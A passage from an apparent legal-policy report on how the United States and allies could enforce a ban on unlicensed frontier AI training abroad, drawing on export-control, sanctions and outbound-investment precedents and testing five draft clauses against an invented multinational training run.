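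In the training example, a control on chips would affect the Portuguese engineer and the host-state data centre as much as the American parent. Congress could copy the November 2026 rule and require a licence for any transfer of advanced chips to a data centre that will be used for unlicensed frontier training. That rule also treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer, so a copy could in theory cover chips the data centre already had. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about earlier data centre deals "contestable", and a data centre owner with no American business might ignore them.

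BIS can also make controls on chips depend on the buyer's parent company. A Chinese company gains little by forming a subsidiary abroad, because the subsidiary could not buy advanced chips freely either. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that BIS restated this in mid-2026 guidance, which Beijing criticised but lawyers regarded as a clarification. A training ban could likewise deny chips to every company in a group that had carried out an unlicensed run.

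The control on people has a firmer basis in international law than the control on chips. Nationality is an accepted ground for regulating an American in Brazil, but a chip's origin in American technology is not among the six common connections in the Restatement. The United States can cite its security and the technology's origin on its territory, but a Brazilian company that bought a Taiwanese chip has reason to ask why Washington should decide how the chip is used. Many companies comply because they need the next generation of chips. If China or another country could make competitive chips without American technology, that pressure would largely disappear, but the United States would still have authority over American engineers.

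Neither kind of control helps much once a developer has published a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and skilled engineers are useful to control because a developer needs both before there is a model to copy.

### Objections to restricting what engineers do

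Much of the disruption in October 2022 came from uncertainty about whom the rule covered. BIS published its answers to companies' questions on 28 October, 16 days after the restrictions on people took effect. It excluded clerical staff and work not directly related to supplying or servicing items for the factories. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* notes that this would have been useful to know on 7 October. By the time BIS published the answers, companies had already removed people whom the rule may never have covered.

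A government can avoid most of this by publishing the exclusions with the rule and giving companies time to work out which staff it covers. It may be tempted to leave the rule vague, because cautious employers will then restrict more than the text requires. But that caution harms people who have done nothing unlawful, and in a training ban it would discourage engineers from joining licensed projects abroad. The phrase "may assist or benefit" in the definition of support is especially risky for AI. Almost any work on data, chips or software may assist a training run somewhere, so a training ban should apply only to people who know of the particular unlicensed run they are supporting.

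The loss of talent is harder to assess. Many of the Americans in China's chip industry were Chinese Americans, some in key technical positions. Sixth Tone quotes an investor who called the choice between job and citizenship "inhuman". The rule no longer covers an engineer who gives up her citizenship, and the United States probably loses her skills for good. A permanent resident can escape the rule even more easily by surrendering her green card. Foreign engineers might also hesitate to become American if citizenship limited where they could work for the rest of their lives.

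The reply is that skilled people are hard to replace. Dane Chamorro of the consultancy Control Risks said that technology is worth nothing without people who can make it work, according to Mezha.Media. Fudzilla reported that a senior engineer at the Chinese company YMTC said some of the Americans had been key to its breakthroughs in flash memory. Both remarks were made in the weeks after the rule and neither is a measurement, but the engineer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's dependence on Americans. If they are right, a government might accept losing some engineers to slow a foreign project by months or years.

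Academic researchers worry that controls on people will restrict ordinary science. Like Part 810, the chipmaking restrictions exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, so an American professor can discuss a published paper with engineers from YMTC. Unpublished advice is a harder case. A professor who spends a summer helping a foreign laboratory fix an unstable training run is providing a service, even if every technique she suggests is in a textbook.

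## Can a ban bind a foreign subsidiary?

A state can try to control a foreign subsidiary by binding the subsidiary itself, by penalising the parent for what the subsidiary does, or by requiring the parent to prevent it. US law uses the first method against Cuba, the second against Iran and the third for investment in China. Binding subsidiaries directly has caused bitter disputes with allies. Requiring the parent to prevent unlicensed training by its subsidiary would probably cause the least conflict.

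A subsidiary ordinarily has the nationality of the state where it was formed, not that of its parent. The American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement held that a state may not ordinarily regulate foreign companies just because its nationals control them. It made an exception for programmes that serve a major national interest and would fail if they left subsidiaries out. A training ban has a good claim to that exception, since one large run abroad could defeat its purpose. But the Restatement also called for a stronger justification when a state gives its orders to the subsidiary rather than to the parent.

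### Cuba: binding the subsidiary itself

The US sanctions on Cuba treat American-controlled foreign companies as if they were American. They apply to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) defines this to include a company, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or companies own or control. A US company's German subsidiary therefore breaks US law itself if it sells to Cuba.

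Placing a holding company between the owner and the subsidiary does not avoid the rule. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, applied it to a Chinese company that an American owner held through a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, according to *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1*, a commentary on the decision.

OFAC can also fine the subsidiary. In 2019 it fined AppliChem, a German chemicals company, about $5.5 million for sales to Cuba that continued after an American group bought the company. The model clause set out earlier uses the same method by counting any entity that Americans control as a US person.

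### Iran: penalising the parent

The Iran rule covers foreign subsidiaries without changing the definition of a US person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by*, a foreign company that a US person owns or controls may not knowingly do business with Iran that would be unlawful for a US person. The prohibition is addressed to the subsidiary, but Congress decided in 2012 that the American parent pays the civil penalty. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) put the rule into effect that December.

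The rule is unusual even for the United States. The *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* describes the Iran programme as the only one under the main sanctions statute that extends most of its prohibitions to all American-controlled foreign companies. The Cuba rules rest on an older wartime law.

A parent can be liable for its subsidiary's violations even if it tried hard to prevent them. Kollmorgen, an American maker of industrial motors and controls, bought a Turkish company called Elsim in 2013. It told Elsim to stop dealing with Iran and trained its staff on the sanctions. Elsim's managers kept sending engineers to Iran and falsified records to hide the trips. Kollmorgen discovered and reported this, and in 2019 agreed to pay $13,381. OFAC also sanctioned the Turkish manager it held responsible. Kollmorgen's good behaviour kept the payment small but was not a complete defence.

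The United States can relax a rule for foreign subsidiaries while keeping it for Americans. From January 2016 until the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, a general licence let subsidiaries do most kinds of business with Iran, while American companies remained barred. A training law could make a similar exception for subsidiaries in any country that joined the AI training agreement and did its own policing of training.

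### China: requiring the parent to prevent it

The US outbound investment rules, 31 CFR Part 850, already tie duties on Americans to the amount of computation used for training abroad. They took effect in January 2025 and cover investments in AI, chips and quantum technology linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets these tests for AI:

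| What the Chinese company develops | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| A system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Not invest |
| A system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| A system of any size intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Not invest |
| Any other system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury |
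| Any other system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury |

The rules regulate investing, so an American engineer who trains a large model in Beijing for a salary does not break them. But "investing" includes leasing or building operations in China when the investor knows this will lead a Chinese entity to develop a covered system. An American developer that leased a data centre in Shanghai and formed a local subsidiary to carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP would probably be making a prohibited investment, even if no Chinese investor took part. The rules would not cover the same project in Malaysia unless it had a Chinese partner or another link to China.

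#### What a parent must do

A US person has duties for any "controlled foreign entity", meaning a foreign company in which it holds more than half the votes or the board's voting power, or a foreign fund that it manages or advises. Majority stakes count in full down a chain of ownership. If an American company holds 60 per cent of a Dutch company, which holds 60 per cent of a Singaporean one, the American company controls both, although its economic share of the Singaporean company is only 36 per cent. If it holds only 50 per cent of the Dutch company, it controls neither. S. 321, the Senate bill on AI work with China, would also count a dominant minority stake, so it would be harder to avoid by giving up a few shares.

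Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024), the parent must "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by the subsidiary that would be unlawful for an American. The Treasury considers whether the parent:

- signed a compliance agreement with the subsidiary
- had shareholder or governance rights and used them
- provided regular training and required internal reports
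- put written controls in place
- tested or audited those controls

The parent must also notify the Treasury of any deal by the subsidiary that would be notifiable if an American made it, within 30 days of the deal's completion. The subsidiary has no duty under either rule, so the United States does not have to claim that the subsidiary is American.

A separate rule covers Americans who run foreign companies that no American controls. A US citizen on the board of a Saudi fund, for example, is barred from knowingly directing it to make a prohibited investment. She avoids liability if she takes no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations. A training ban could treat American executives at foreign laboratories the same way, though recusal would be harder for a chief scientist whose job is to plan the training run.

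#### The December 2025 Act and the 2026 proposal

In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the technologies. The act also covers Americans who knowingly direct a foreign company's notifiable deals as well as its prohibited ones. The provisions last seven years.

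According to Pillsbury, the Act requires the Treasury to collect notifications of deals by US persons and the foreign entities they control, but permits rather than requires it to prohibit deals. Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities* reads the power to prohibit as covering the controlled entities themselves. If that is right, the Treasury could move from imposing a duty on parent companies to the more contentious method it uses for Cuba.

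The compute thresholds may soon disappear. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban investment in covered foreign companies that develop any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Despite its name, the term covers almost anything that runs on an AI model, including warehouse robots. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to rapid AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. The existing rules still apply, and the final ones are due by 13 March 2027, according to Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

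A training ban could not drop its threshold so easily. Refusing to invest in any Chinese AI company costs American investors some profit, but forbidding Americans to train any model abroad would shut down ordinary research and business.

The proposal is also meant to stop companies from escaping the rules by moving. Rhodium Group notes that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, after Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the new test, a company's main place of business would count as well as its headquarters. In a training ban, the FCPA's main-place-of-business rule would serve the same purpose for parent companies.

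There is little public evidence yet of how well the duty on parents works. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year. Before the programme began, the department had estimated 318 a year, a deliberately high figure. Americans may have stopped making these investments, or some may not have reported them.

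### Fruehauf: a French court takes over the company

Host states have resisted American control of subsidiaries since at least the 1960s. Fruehauf-France, a lorry-trailer maker that was two-thirds American-owned, had agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French company Berliet, which planned to send them on to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale, and the parent told its subsidiary to cancel.

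The subsidiary's French directors went to court instead. A judge appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. The court feared that cancelling the contract would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter because the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

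Even if a ban places the duty on the parent company, a court in the subsidiary's country may stop it from controlling the subsidiary. The American order in *Fruehauf* was addressed to the parent, but a French court could defeat it because the subsidiary had a contract, local directors and everything it needed to build the trailers.

Three months is also long enough for a frontier training run. If a subsidiary had promised a model to a local customer, a court might appoint an administrator to finish training it. The parent would be in a stronger position than Fruehauf was if it supplied the engineers and kept the training code and the saved copies of the model at home. The administrator could then take over the chips but might be unable to continue the run.

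### The Soviet pipeline and the *Sensor* judgment

The largest dispute began in June 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. He had already restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment after Poland declared martial law. He now extended these restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

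The European Community protested that the measures broke international law. Britain forbade several companies to comply. France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built for the pipeline. When Dresser-France delivered them, the US Commerce Department cut the company off from American goods and technology. Dresser-France's engineers also lost access to technical data on the group's computers in Pittsburgh.

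In September a court in The Hague considered whether the American rule could excuse a Dutch subsidiary from its contract. Sensor Nederland, which belonged to a Houston company, had sold a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor argued that the embargo prevented delivery. The court ordered it to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

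The court reasoned that Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law. A 1956 treaty supported this, since the Netherlands and the United States had each agreed to treat companies formed under the other's law as the other's nationals. The court also found that the sale had no direct effect in the United States and that the embargo served foreign policy rather than the kind of security interest that justifies regulating foreigners.

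A training ban would have a stronger security argument than the pipeline embargo did, at least if judges accepted that the model was dangerous, but it would face the same objection about the subsidiary's nationality. A government that plans to bind subsidiaries directly should therefore first check its investment treaties with likely host states.

Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them. The United States had been trying to overrule governments that wanted the gas and the factory jobs. A state hosting an AI laboratory would similarly want the laboratory.

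### Laws that forbid companies to comply

Several governments have blocking statutes, which forbid companies from obeying specified foreign laws. Canada has used one against the US embargo on Cuba. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shops, then put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate.

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 and updated it in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. It forbids companies formed in EU countries, including American-owned subsidiaries, to comply with the American laws it lists. These include the Cuba and Iran rules described above. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if it would otherwise suffer serious harm. It can also sue for losses that someone else causes by applying the listed laws.

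The leading case, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), shows how hard a blocking statute is to enforce. Soon after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered the company to act.

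The court also held that a company may normally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. Even then, a national court should not force the company to continue the contract if the likely economic losses would be disproportionate, and that court can consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission. A subsidiary that cancelled a training run could similarly say that the project had become too expensive, and a customer might struggle to prove otherwise.

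China's laws could create a sharper conflict. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules that let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' dealings with other countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, forbids any organisation to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and it lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Regulations issued in March 2025 give more detail on how officials can act against those who comply with such measures.

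These laws could apply to an American company's Shanghai subsidiary if it dropped a Chinese customer because of American law. A training ban that covered every country and every unlicensed developer would be easier to defend against a charge of discrimination than S. 321, which names China. But Chinese officials would have considerable discretion in applying their laws. Rhodium Group also reported in October 2026 that Beijing was building up its own outbound restrictions, so American and Chinese rules could increasingly cover the same companies.

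### When the two laws really conflict

In some American cases, a company has a defence if a foreign government compelled it to break US law on that government's territory. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies defeated a competition claim because Venezuela had forbidden them to supply the plaintiff. The court thought it unfair to punish them for obeying the government of the country where they operated.

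Permission or encouragement from the host state is not enough for a defence. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives whose company had sold water-treatment products to Cuba through foreign affiliates cited Canadian, British and EU blocking laws in their defence. A federal court in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss the charges because these laws did not require anyone to trade with Cuba. Most such defences to a training ban would fail for the same reason, since host states usually allow training without requiring it.

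A formal order to continue training would be different, particularly if the company faced prosecution or the loss of its chips for disobeying. Courts would still ask how the company got into that position. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court excused a Swiss company that could not produce bank records because of Swiss secrecy law, but only after considering whether it had acted in good faith. A court would have much less reason to excuse a developer that moved its training to a country known for issuing such orders.

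Companies usually try to avoid testing the defence. They can apply for a licence from one government or an exemption from the other. They can have the parent's American staff withdraw from the decision, or end the project and give a commercial reason. If none of this works, the parent may sell the subsidiary. Congress encouraged sales in the Iran law by letting parents escape penalties if they sold within a grace period. This made sense for trade with Iran, but selling a subsidiary during an unlicensed training run would let the run continue under a new owner.

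### Which method suits a training ban?

The methods differ most when the parent and the subsidiary disagree, or when the host state intervenes. The table assumes that a member state's law applies to an American-style corporate group whose subsidiary is in a non-member state.

| Method | The subsidiary trains in secret against the parent's orders | The host state orders an existing run to continue |
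|---|---|---|
| Bind the subsidiary | The subsidiary commits an offence | The subsidiary must break one country's law, though it may plead compulsion |
| Penalise the parent | The parent pays, though perhaps less if it tried to prevent the run | The parent pays unless the law gives it a defence |
| Require the parent to prevent training | The parent is liable only if its precautions were inadequate | The parent is not liable if it did all it reasonably could |

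Binding the subsidiary adds less than it seems to. If the host state joins the agreement, its own law will cover the subsidiary. If the host doesn't join, the member state can rarely collect a fine there, and the host has a strong argument that a foreign government is regulating its company. Binding the subsidiary is most useful when it has customers, bank accounts or suppliers in a member state.

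A duty on the parent to prevent training is easier to defend. The parent is a national of the member state and can do most of what the law requires at headquarters. It can refuse to pay for chips, withhold its code and require its own approval for any large training run. A host government would struggle to argue that a foreign shareholder must finance a project. The law also needs no special defence for cases where the host government orders the subsidiary to train, because a parent that has tried to stop the training cannot reasonably be expected to prevent it.

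A parent company may treat "reasonable steps" as paperwork. It could train its staff, sign the agreements and still ignore an unlicensed run that its executives quietly wanted. Congress could reduce this risk by making some steps compulsory, such as requiring the parent to veto any large purchase or rental of chips by an unlicensed subsidiary. If an unlicensed run took place anyway, the parent would have to prove that it had complied.

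Timing also matters, because a parent has the most influence before the subsidiary acquires its own chips, staff and customers. After that, an administrator like the one in *Fruehauf* could do much without the parent. The law should also require official approval before a parent sells a subsidiary that owns a large cluster or the weights of a frontier model.

The model clause would need two changes. Congress would delete controlled entities from its definition of a US person and add this duty:

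> A United States person must take all reasonable steps to prevent any entity it controls, wherever organised, from training a covered model without a recognised licence.

"Controls" should have the broad meaning used in S. 321, so that a parent could not escape the ban by reducing its stake to 49 per cent while still choosing the managers. The clause's separate ban on directing, funding and providing services would still cover a parent that took part in the training run. If a subsidiary defied its parent, the government could restrict the subsidiary's supply of advanced chips, as the United States did with technology for Dresser-France, without claiming that the subsidiary was American.

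## Who would be covered in one training run spread over several countries?

None of these precedents has a clause that would cover everyone who contributes to a large training run abroad. Applying each one to the same facts shows whom it would miss.

### An invented training run

The facts in this example are invented. The United States and Canada belong to an agreement that forbids unlicensed training above 10^26 FLOP. An AI company in California wholly owns a subsidiary organised in a non-member state. The subsidiary rents chips there and trains a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The host state allows the run, but no member state has licensed it. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would occupy about 160,000 H100s for three months, and at Clark's rough 2024 prices it would cost about $500 million.

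These people and organisations contribute:

- The parent's executives approve the run in California and pay $400 million of the bill.
- The project lead is a Canadian who lives in the host state and works for the subsidiary.
- An American engineer works for the subsidiary at the data centre.
- A Brazilian engineer on a US work visa logs in from Seattle and restarts the run when it fails. She works for the parent.
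- An Indian programmer with US permanent residence supplies training code as a freelancer. She is spending six months in Bangalore and sends the code straight to the subsidiary.
- A fund from another non-member state pays the data centre the remaining $100 million in return for a share of the model's revenue. It has no American owners, staff or bank accounts.

Brazil and India have not joined the agreement. We assume for now that everyone knows how large the run is and that it has no licence.

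### Five ways to word the ban

1. The territorial ban reads "No person may train a covered model without a licence" and does not mention place.
2. The chemical weapons clause adapts section 229 of the US criminal code. Nobody may knowingly train a covered model without a licence, or "assist or induce, in any way" someone else to do so. The United States has jurisdiction over acts on its territory and acts abroad by its nationals.
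3. The bribery-style clause adapts the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) and its list of covered people.
4. The support clause adapts export law. US persons, including permanent residents and anyone in the United States, may not do work that they know may assist an unlicensed run.
5. The controlled-entity clause adapts the Iran sanctions. It binds US persons, defined as in the support clause, and the foreign companies they own or control. It also borrows a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited facilitation*, under which US persons may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreigner's deal that would be unlawful for an American.

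Canada passes its own version of whichever clause the United States chooses. In the table, "yes" means the American law covers the participant, and "Canada" means only the Canadian law does.

| Participant | Territorial ban | Chemical weapons clause | Bribery-style clause | Support clause | Controlled-entity clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American parent | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary | No | No | Only as the parent's agent | No | Yes |
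| Canadian project lead | No | Canada | Canada, and the US if he is the parent's agent | Canada | Canada |
| American engineer on site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian engineer in Seattle | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident in Bangalore | No | No | Only with a link to US commerce | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign fund | No | No | No | No | No |

### Why the clauses give different answers

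It is unclear whether the territorial ban covers the Brazilian engineer, because she types her commands in Seattle but the chips are abroad. Companies are generally liable for what their employees do at work, so if a court found that she was training the model in Seattle, the parent would count as training it there too. The parent could avoid most of that risk by giving her job to someone in the host state.

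The chemical weapons clause covers the parent because the statute it is based on, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities*, bans the conduct for "any person" and deals with jurisdiction separately. On that wording, the subsidiary's foreign staff break the law even though the United States could not try them, so the parent can be guilty of assisting them from California. A defence lawyer might reply that Congress did not mean to outlaw what foreigners do in their own countries. Adding "wherever the training takes place" to the ban on assistance would settle the point.

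Governments can widen this clause. OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) quotes a model law for the Chemical Weapons Convention that covers "acts or omissions" by nationals abroad. A training ban with that wording might cover an American on the subsidiary's board who let the run go ahead, if she had a legal duty to stop it. Sweden applied its chemical weapons offence to people of any nationality. A training ban that did the same would cover every individual in the table, but international law does not yet treat frontier training as an offence that any state may punish.

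Whether the bribery-style clause covers the Canadian depends on who controls him. After *Hoskins*, prosecutors would ask who hired him, who sets his pay and who can dismiss him. If the parent does all three, he is probably its agent, even though his contract is with the subsidiary. The Brazilian engineer's case is much clearer. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by persons other than issuers or domestic concerns* covers foreigners who act "while in the territory of the United States", so the clause would cover her even if she worked for the subsidiary and was only visiting Seattle for a week.

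Because the programmer in Bangalore is a US permanent resident, not a US national, prosecutors would need a link to interstate commerce, which the U.S. Code defines to include communication "between any foreign country and any State". Emailing a draft to California would probably be enough, but sending it to the host country through foreign servers would not.

The support clause covers the programmer wherever she sends the code, but careless drafting could exempt most of the people the clause reaches in this example. If Congress copied the chip-factory rule's exemption for people working for, or on behalf of, American and allied companies, the Brazilian engineer would be exempt because the parent employs him. The American and the programmer could claim the exemption too, by arguing that they were working on the parent's behalf.

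The controlled-entity clause is the only one that clearly covers the subsidiary. Selling shares to the fund might not take the subsidiary outside the clause. Under the Iran rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an American person or firm controls a foreign company if it holds at least 50 per cent of the equity by vote or value, has a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls the company's "actions, policies, or personnel decisions". A joint venture split equally with the fund would still count, and one in which the parent held 40 per cent but chose the chief scientist might too.

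None of the five clauses covers the fund, whose only link to a member state is the project itself. The bribery-style clause covers shareholders who act on an American company's behalf, so it might apply if the fund owned part of the parent and paid at the parent's request. In the U.S. Senate bill S. 321, the penalties for financing Chinese AI companies extend to anyone who "causes a violation". Under similar wording, a prosecutor could argue that the fund's money caused the American engineer to break the ban. But the fund acted entirely abroad, and its own government would have good grounds to object.

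### If the developer splits the run

Dividing the run in half would leave each half above the threshold, at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the developer instead splits the run into six stages of about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, three in the host state and three in another non-member state. After each stage, staff copy the partly trained model to the other data centre and continue training there.

If the threshold applies to each stage separately, splitting the training defeats all five clauses. The remedy is to add up all the computation used to train the model, whoever performed it and wherever. The total would then pass 10^26 during the second stage. The same rule would cover two data centres that trained one model at the same time. If a member state hosted one of the stages, its territorial ban would also count the work done abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits later training of an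 existing model and forbids parties to disperse chips to avoid monitoring, but its definition of a training run does not expressly add up successive stages.

Counting all of a model's training compute together creates a problem for people who adapt existing models. If the developer published this model, a student who adjusted it on a single H100 for an afternoon would add only about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, but would still be covered because the total was already above the limit. The law could ignore further training below a tenth of the main threshold, the ratio Scher and colleagues use, unless it was part of a larger plan. Without the rule on larger plans, a developer could add the last 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over forty steps, each small enough to be ignored.

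Splitting the run also makes knowledge harder to prove. The American engineer might work on one stage and believe it was the whole run. A partly trained model that already performed well should make her suspicious, but suspicion does not always count as knowledge.

### If the American engineer only reviews results

Suppose the American engineer never touches the chips or the code and only studies the model's test results. The territorial ban still does not cover her. Under the other clauses, it matters whether her reports can affect the run.

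If the project lead uses her findings to change the training data halfway through, she is assisting the run, and all four clauses probably still cover her. If she sees only the finished model, the chemical weapons and bribery-style clauses probably don't, because there is no training left to assist. The controlled-entity clause probably doesn't either, unless she had to approve each stage of the run. The support clause is the hardest to avoid because it covers any employment she knows "may assist or benefit" unlicensed training, and the subsidiary may use her findings in its next run.

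Governments would want some people to do this work, such as an American at an independent institute who might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and then warn the authorities. A training ban could let outside testers report dangers but forbid them to advise the developer on improving the model. That line would be hard to apply, because a developer who learns from a report that the model fails at some task also learns what to fix.

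### If the weights come home

Suppose the parent copies the finished weights to its servers in Nevada six months after the run. Any liability for the training remains. Whether the copying is itself an offence matters most under the territorial ban, which may not have covered any of the project until then.

A ban that covered only training would not cover the copying. A ban on supporting training would cover it only if the parent meant to train the model further. The chemical weapons clause would cover it if Congress also adapted section 229's bans on receiving, possessing or using a chemical weapon. The parent would then commit an offence in Nevada, and prosecutors would not need to prove who did what abroad. S. 321 instead forbids importing AI technology developed in China.

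An import ban would not stop the parent from leaving the weights in the host state and selling access to the model over the internet. A ban on using the model would close this gap but could make its customers offenders, so it should apply only to the developer and to companies that knowingly sell access.

Possession raises a similar difficulty if the weights become public, since thousands of people might download them without knowing how the developer trained the model. Section 229 offers a partial solution by exempting people authorised to hold a chemical weapon until it is destroyed and, in an emergency, otherwise innocent people trying to destroy or seize one. A training ban could exempt authorised researchers and anyone handing a leaked copy to the authorities, but it would also need a rule for ordinary users of published weights.

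### If AI agents do the engineering

Suppose the parent replaces the project lead, both engineers and the programmer with AI agents. The agents run on its servers in California, where they write the training code, watch the run and restart it after failures. One manager sets their goals and reads a daily report.

An AI agent is not a legal person or a national of any state, so a rule on nationals abroad no longer covers anyone. But the parent now does the engineering in California, where the United States has territorial jurisdiction. Every clause except the territorial ban still covers the parent for helping the run from home. The territorial ban also becomes more useful because more of the work is done in the United States, although the doubt about where training happens would remain.

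The result changes if the subsidiary operates the agents on chips in the host state. If the parent no longer pays for or directs the run, only the controlled-entity clause clearly applies. Agents could therefore shift importance from rules on engineers to rules on companies.

The subsidiary might also rent its agents from an unrelated American AI provider with millions of customers. The support clause would make the provider liable if it knew its agents were helping an unlicensed run, but not merely for selling a general service. A government that discovered the run could notify the provider, which would then have to stop serving that customer.

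### What must each person know?

The run is unlawful because of its size and its lack of a licence. If some participants don't know these facts, who is guilty depends on the offence's mental element, meaning what the accused must have intended, known or suspected.

| Clause | Mental element in the model | What a training ban should require |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial ban | None stated | Recklessness for whoever operates the run |
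| Chemical weapons clause | Knowledge | Knowledge of both facts, and a material contribution |
| Bribery-style clause | A corrupt purpose, and wilfulness before an individual goes to prison | Knowledge of both facts |
| Support clause | Knowledge that the work may help | Knowledge that the work will help a particular unlicensed run |
| Controlled-entity clause | Knowledge, or reason to know | The same for companies facing civil penalties, but actual knowledge for individuals facing prison |

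The FCPA's word "corruptly" would not work in a training ban because it implies a wrongful purpose, which an engineer who hoped the model would cure cancer could deny having. A requirement of intent to break the agreement would fail for the same reason. S. 321 uses "intentionally" for its research offence, but a programmer can intend to write code without knowing whose project it is for. Courts would probably require that knowledge too, but a training ban should state the requirement explicitly.

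The choice of test matters most for someone like the freelance programmer. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her code will go into an unlicensed run, she might be reckless to continue, but she does not know that it will. At 80 per cent, she would probably be aware of a "high probability", which export law treats as knowledge. At 55 per cent, the answer might depend on the test's exact wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have known. Under such a test, she could be guilty of helping an unlicensed run even if she had honestly failed to recognise it.

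The FCPA handles honest mistakes better, because its "high probability" test exempts a person who actually believes that the fact is untrue. An engineer who believed a forged licence her manager showed her would therefore be safe. This test is probably the best one for people who help with a run.

Operators need a stricter rule, because they can count the FLOP and check the licence. A company that went over the threshold because it had stopped counting should not escape liability by pleading ignorance. Recklessness is a suitable standard for the subsidiary and for anyone at the parent who controls the run. It would also cover a manager who gave AI agents $500 million, told them to build the best model they could and did not ask what they were doing. A knowledge test might excuse her, because the information would be in the agents' records and she would not know it.

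Requiring knowledge of the run would not protect every bystander. An accountant in California might know all about the run but only record the payments. The eCFR excludes clerical work from its chip-factory restrictions but not from its general ban on support, so a clause that copied only the general ban could make the accountant liable. The same section's licensing standards rule out permission for weapons work if the applicant's help would make a "material contribution". A training ban could likewise make individuals liable only if they made a material contribution. It would still cover the programmer if the run depended on her code.

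People who are unsure should also be able to ask the regulator. Under the FCPA, the attorney general must answer a company's question about a planned deal within 30 days, and courts presume that any deal the attorney general approves is lawful. A training regulator could offer engineers the same service before they accept a job. That would not help someone who discovers halfway through a three-month run that it is unlicensed, so the law should also protect anyone who promptly stops work and reports the run.

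## How can a state detect and punish training on another state's soil?

A state has to punish training abroad either from home or with another government's help, because its police have no powers there. It can arrest an engineer who comes back, seize her property at home, or ask a third country to extradite her if she travels there. It can put far more pressure on a large company than on an engineer who is willing to stay abroad permanently. Most of these methods are slow, so they would usually take effect after the training run had finished.

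### No police powers without the host's consent

Under the rule in the *Lotus* case, police need another country's permission to arrest a suspect or search a data centre there, even if the suspect is a citizen of their own country.

Governments sometimes ignore this rule. In 1990 men working for US drug agents kidnapped Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. The US Supreme Court held in 1992 that he could still stand trial, because the extradition treaty with Mexico did not forbid abduction. The trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence. An American court might also try an engineer whom agents had seized at a foreign laboratory. But the seizure would break international law, and other governments would be less willing to join an agreement that its members enforced by kidnapping.

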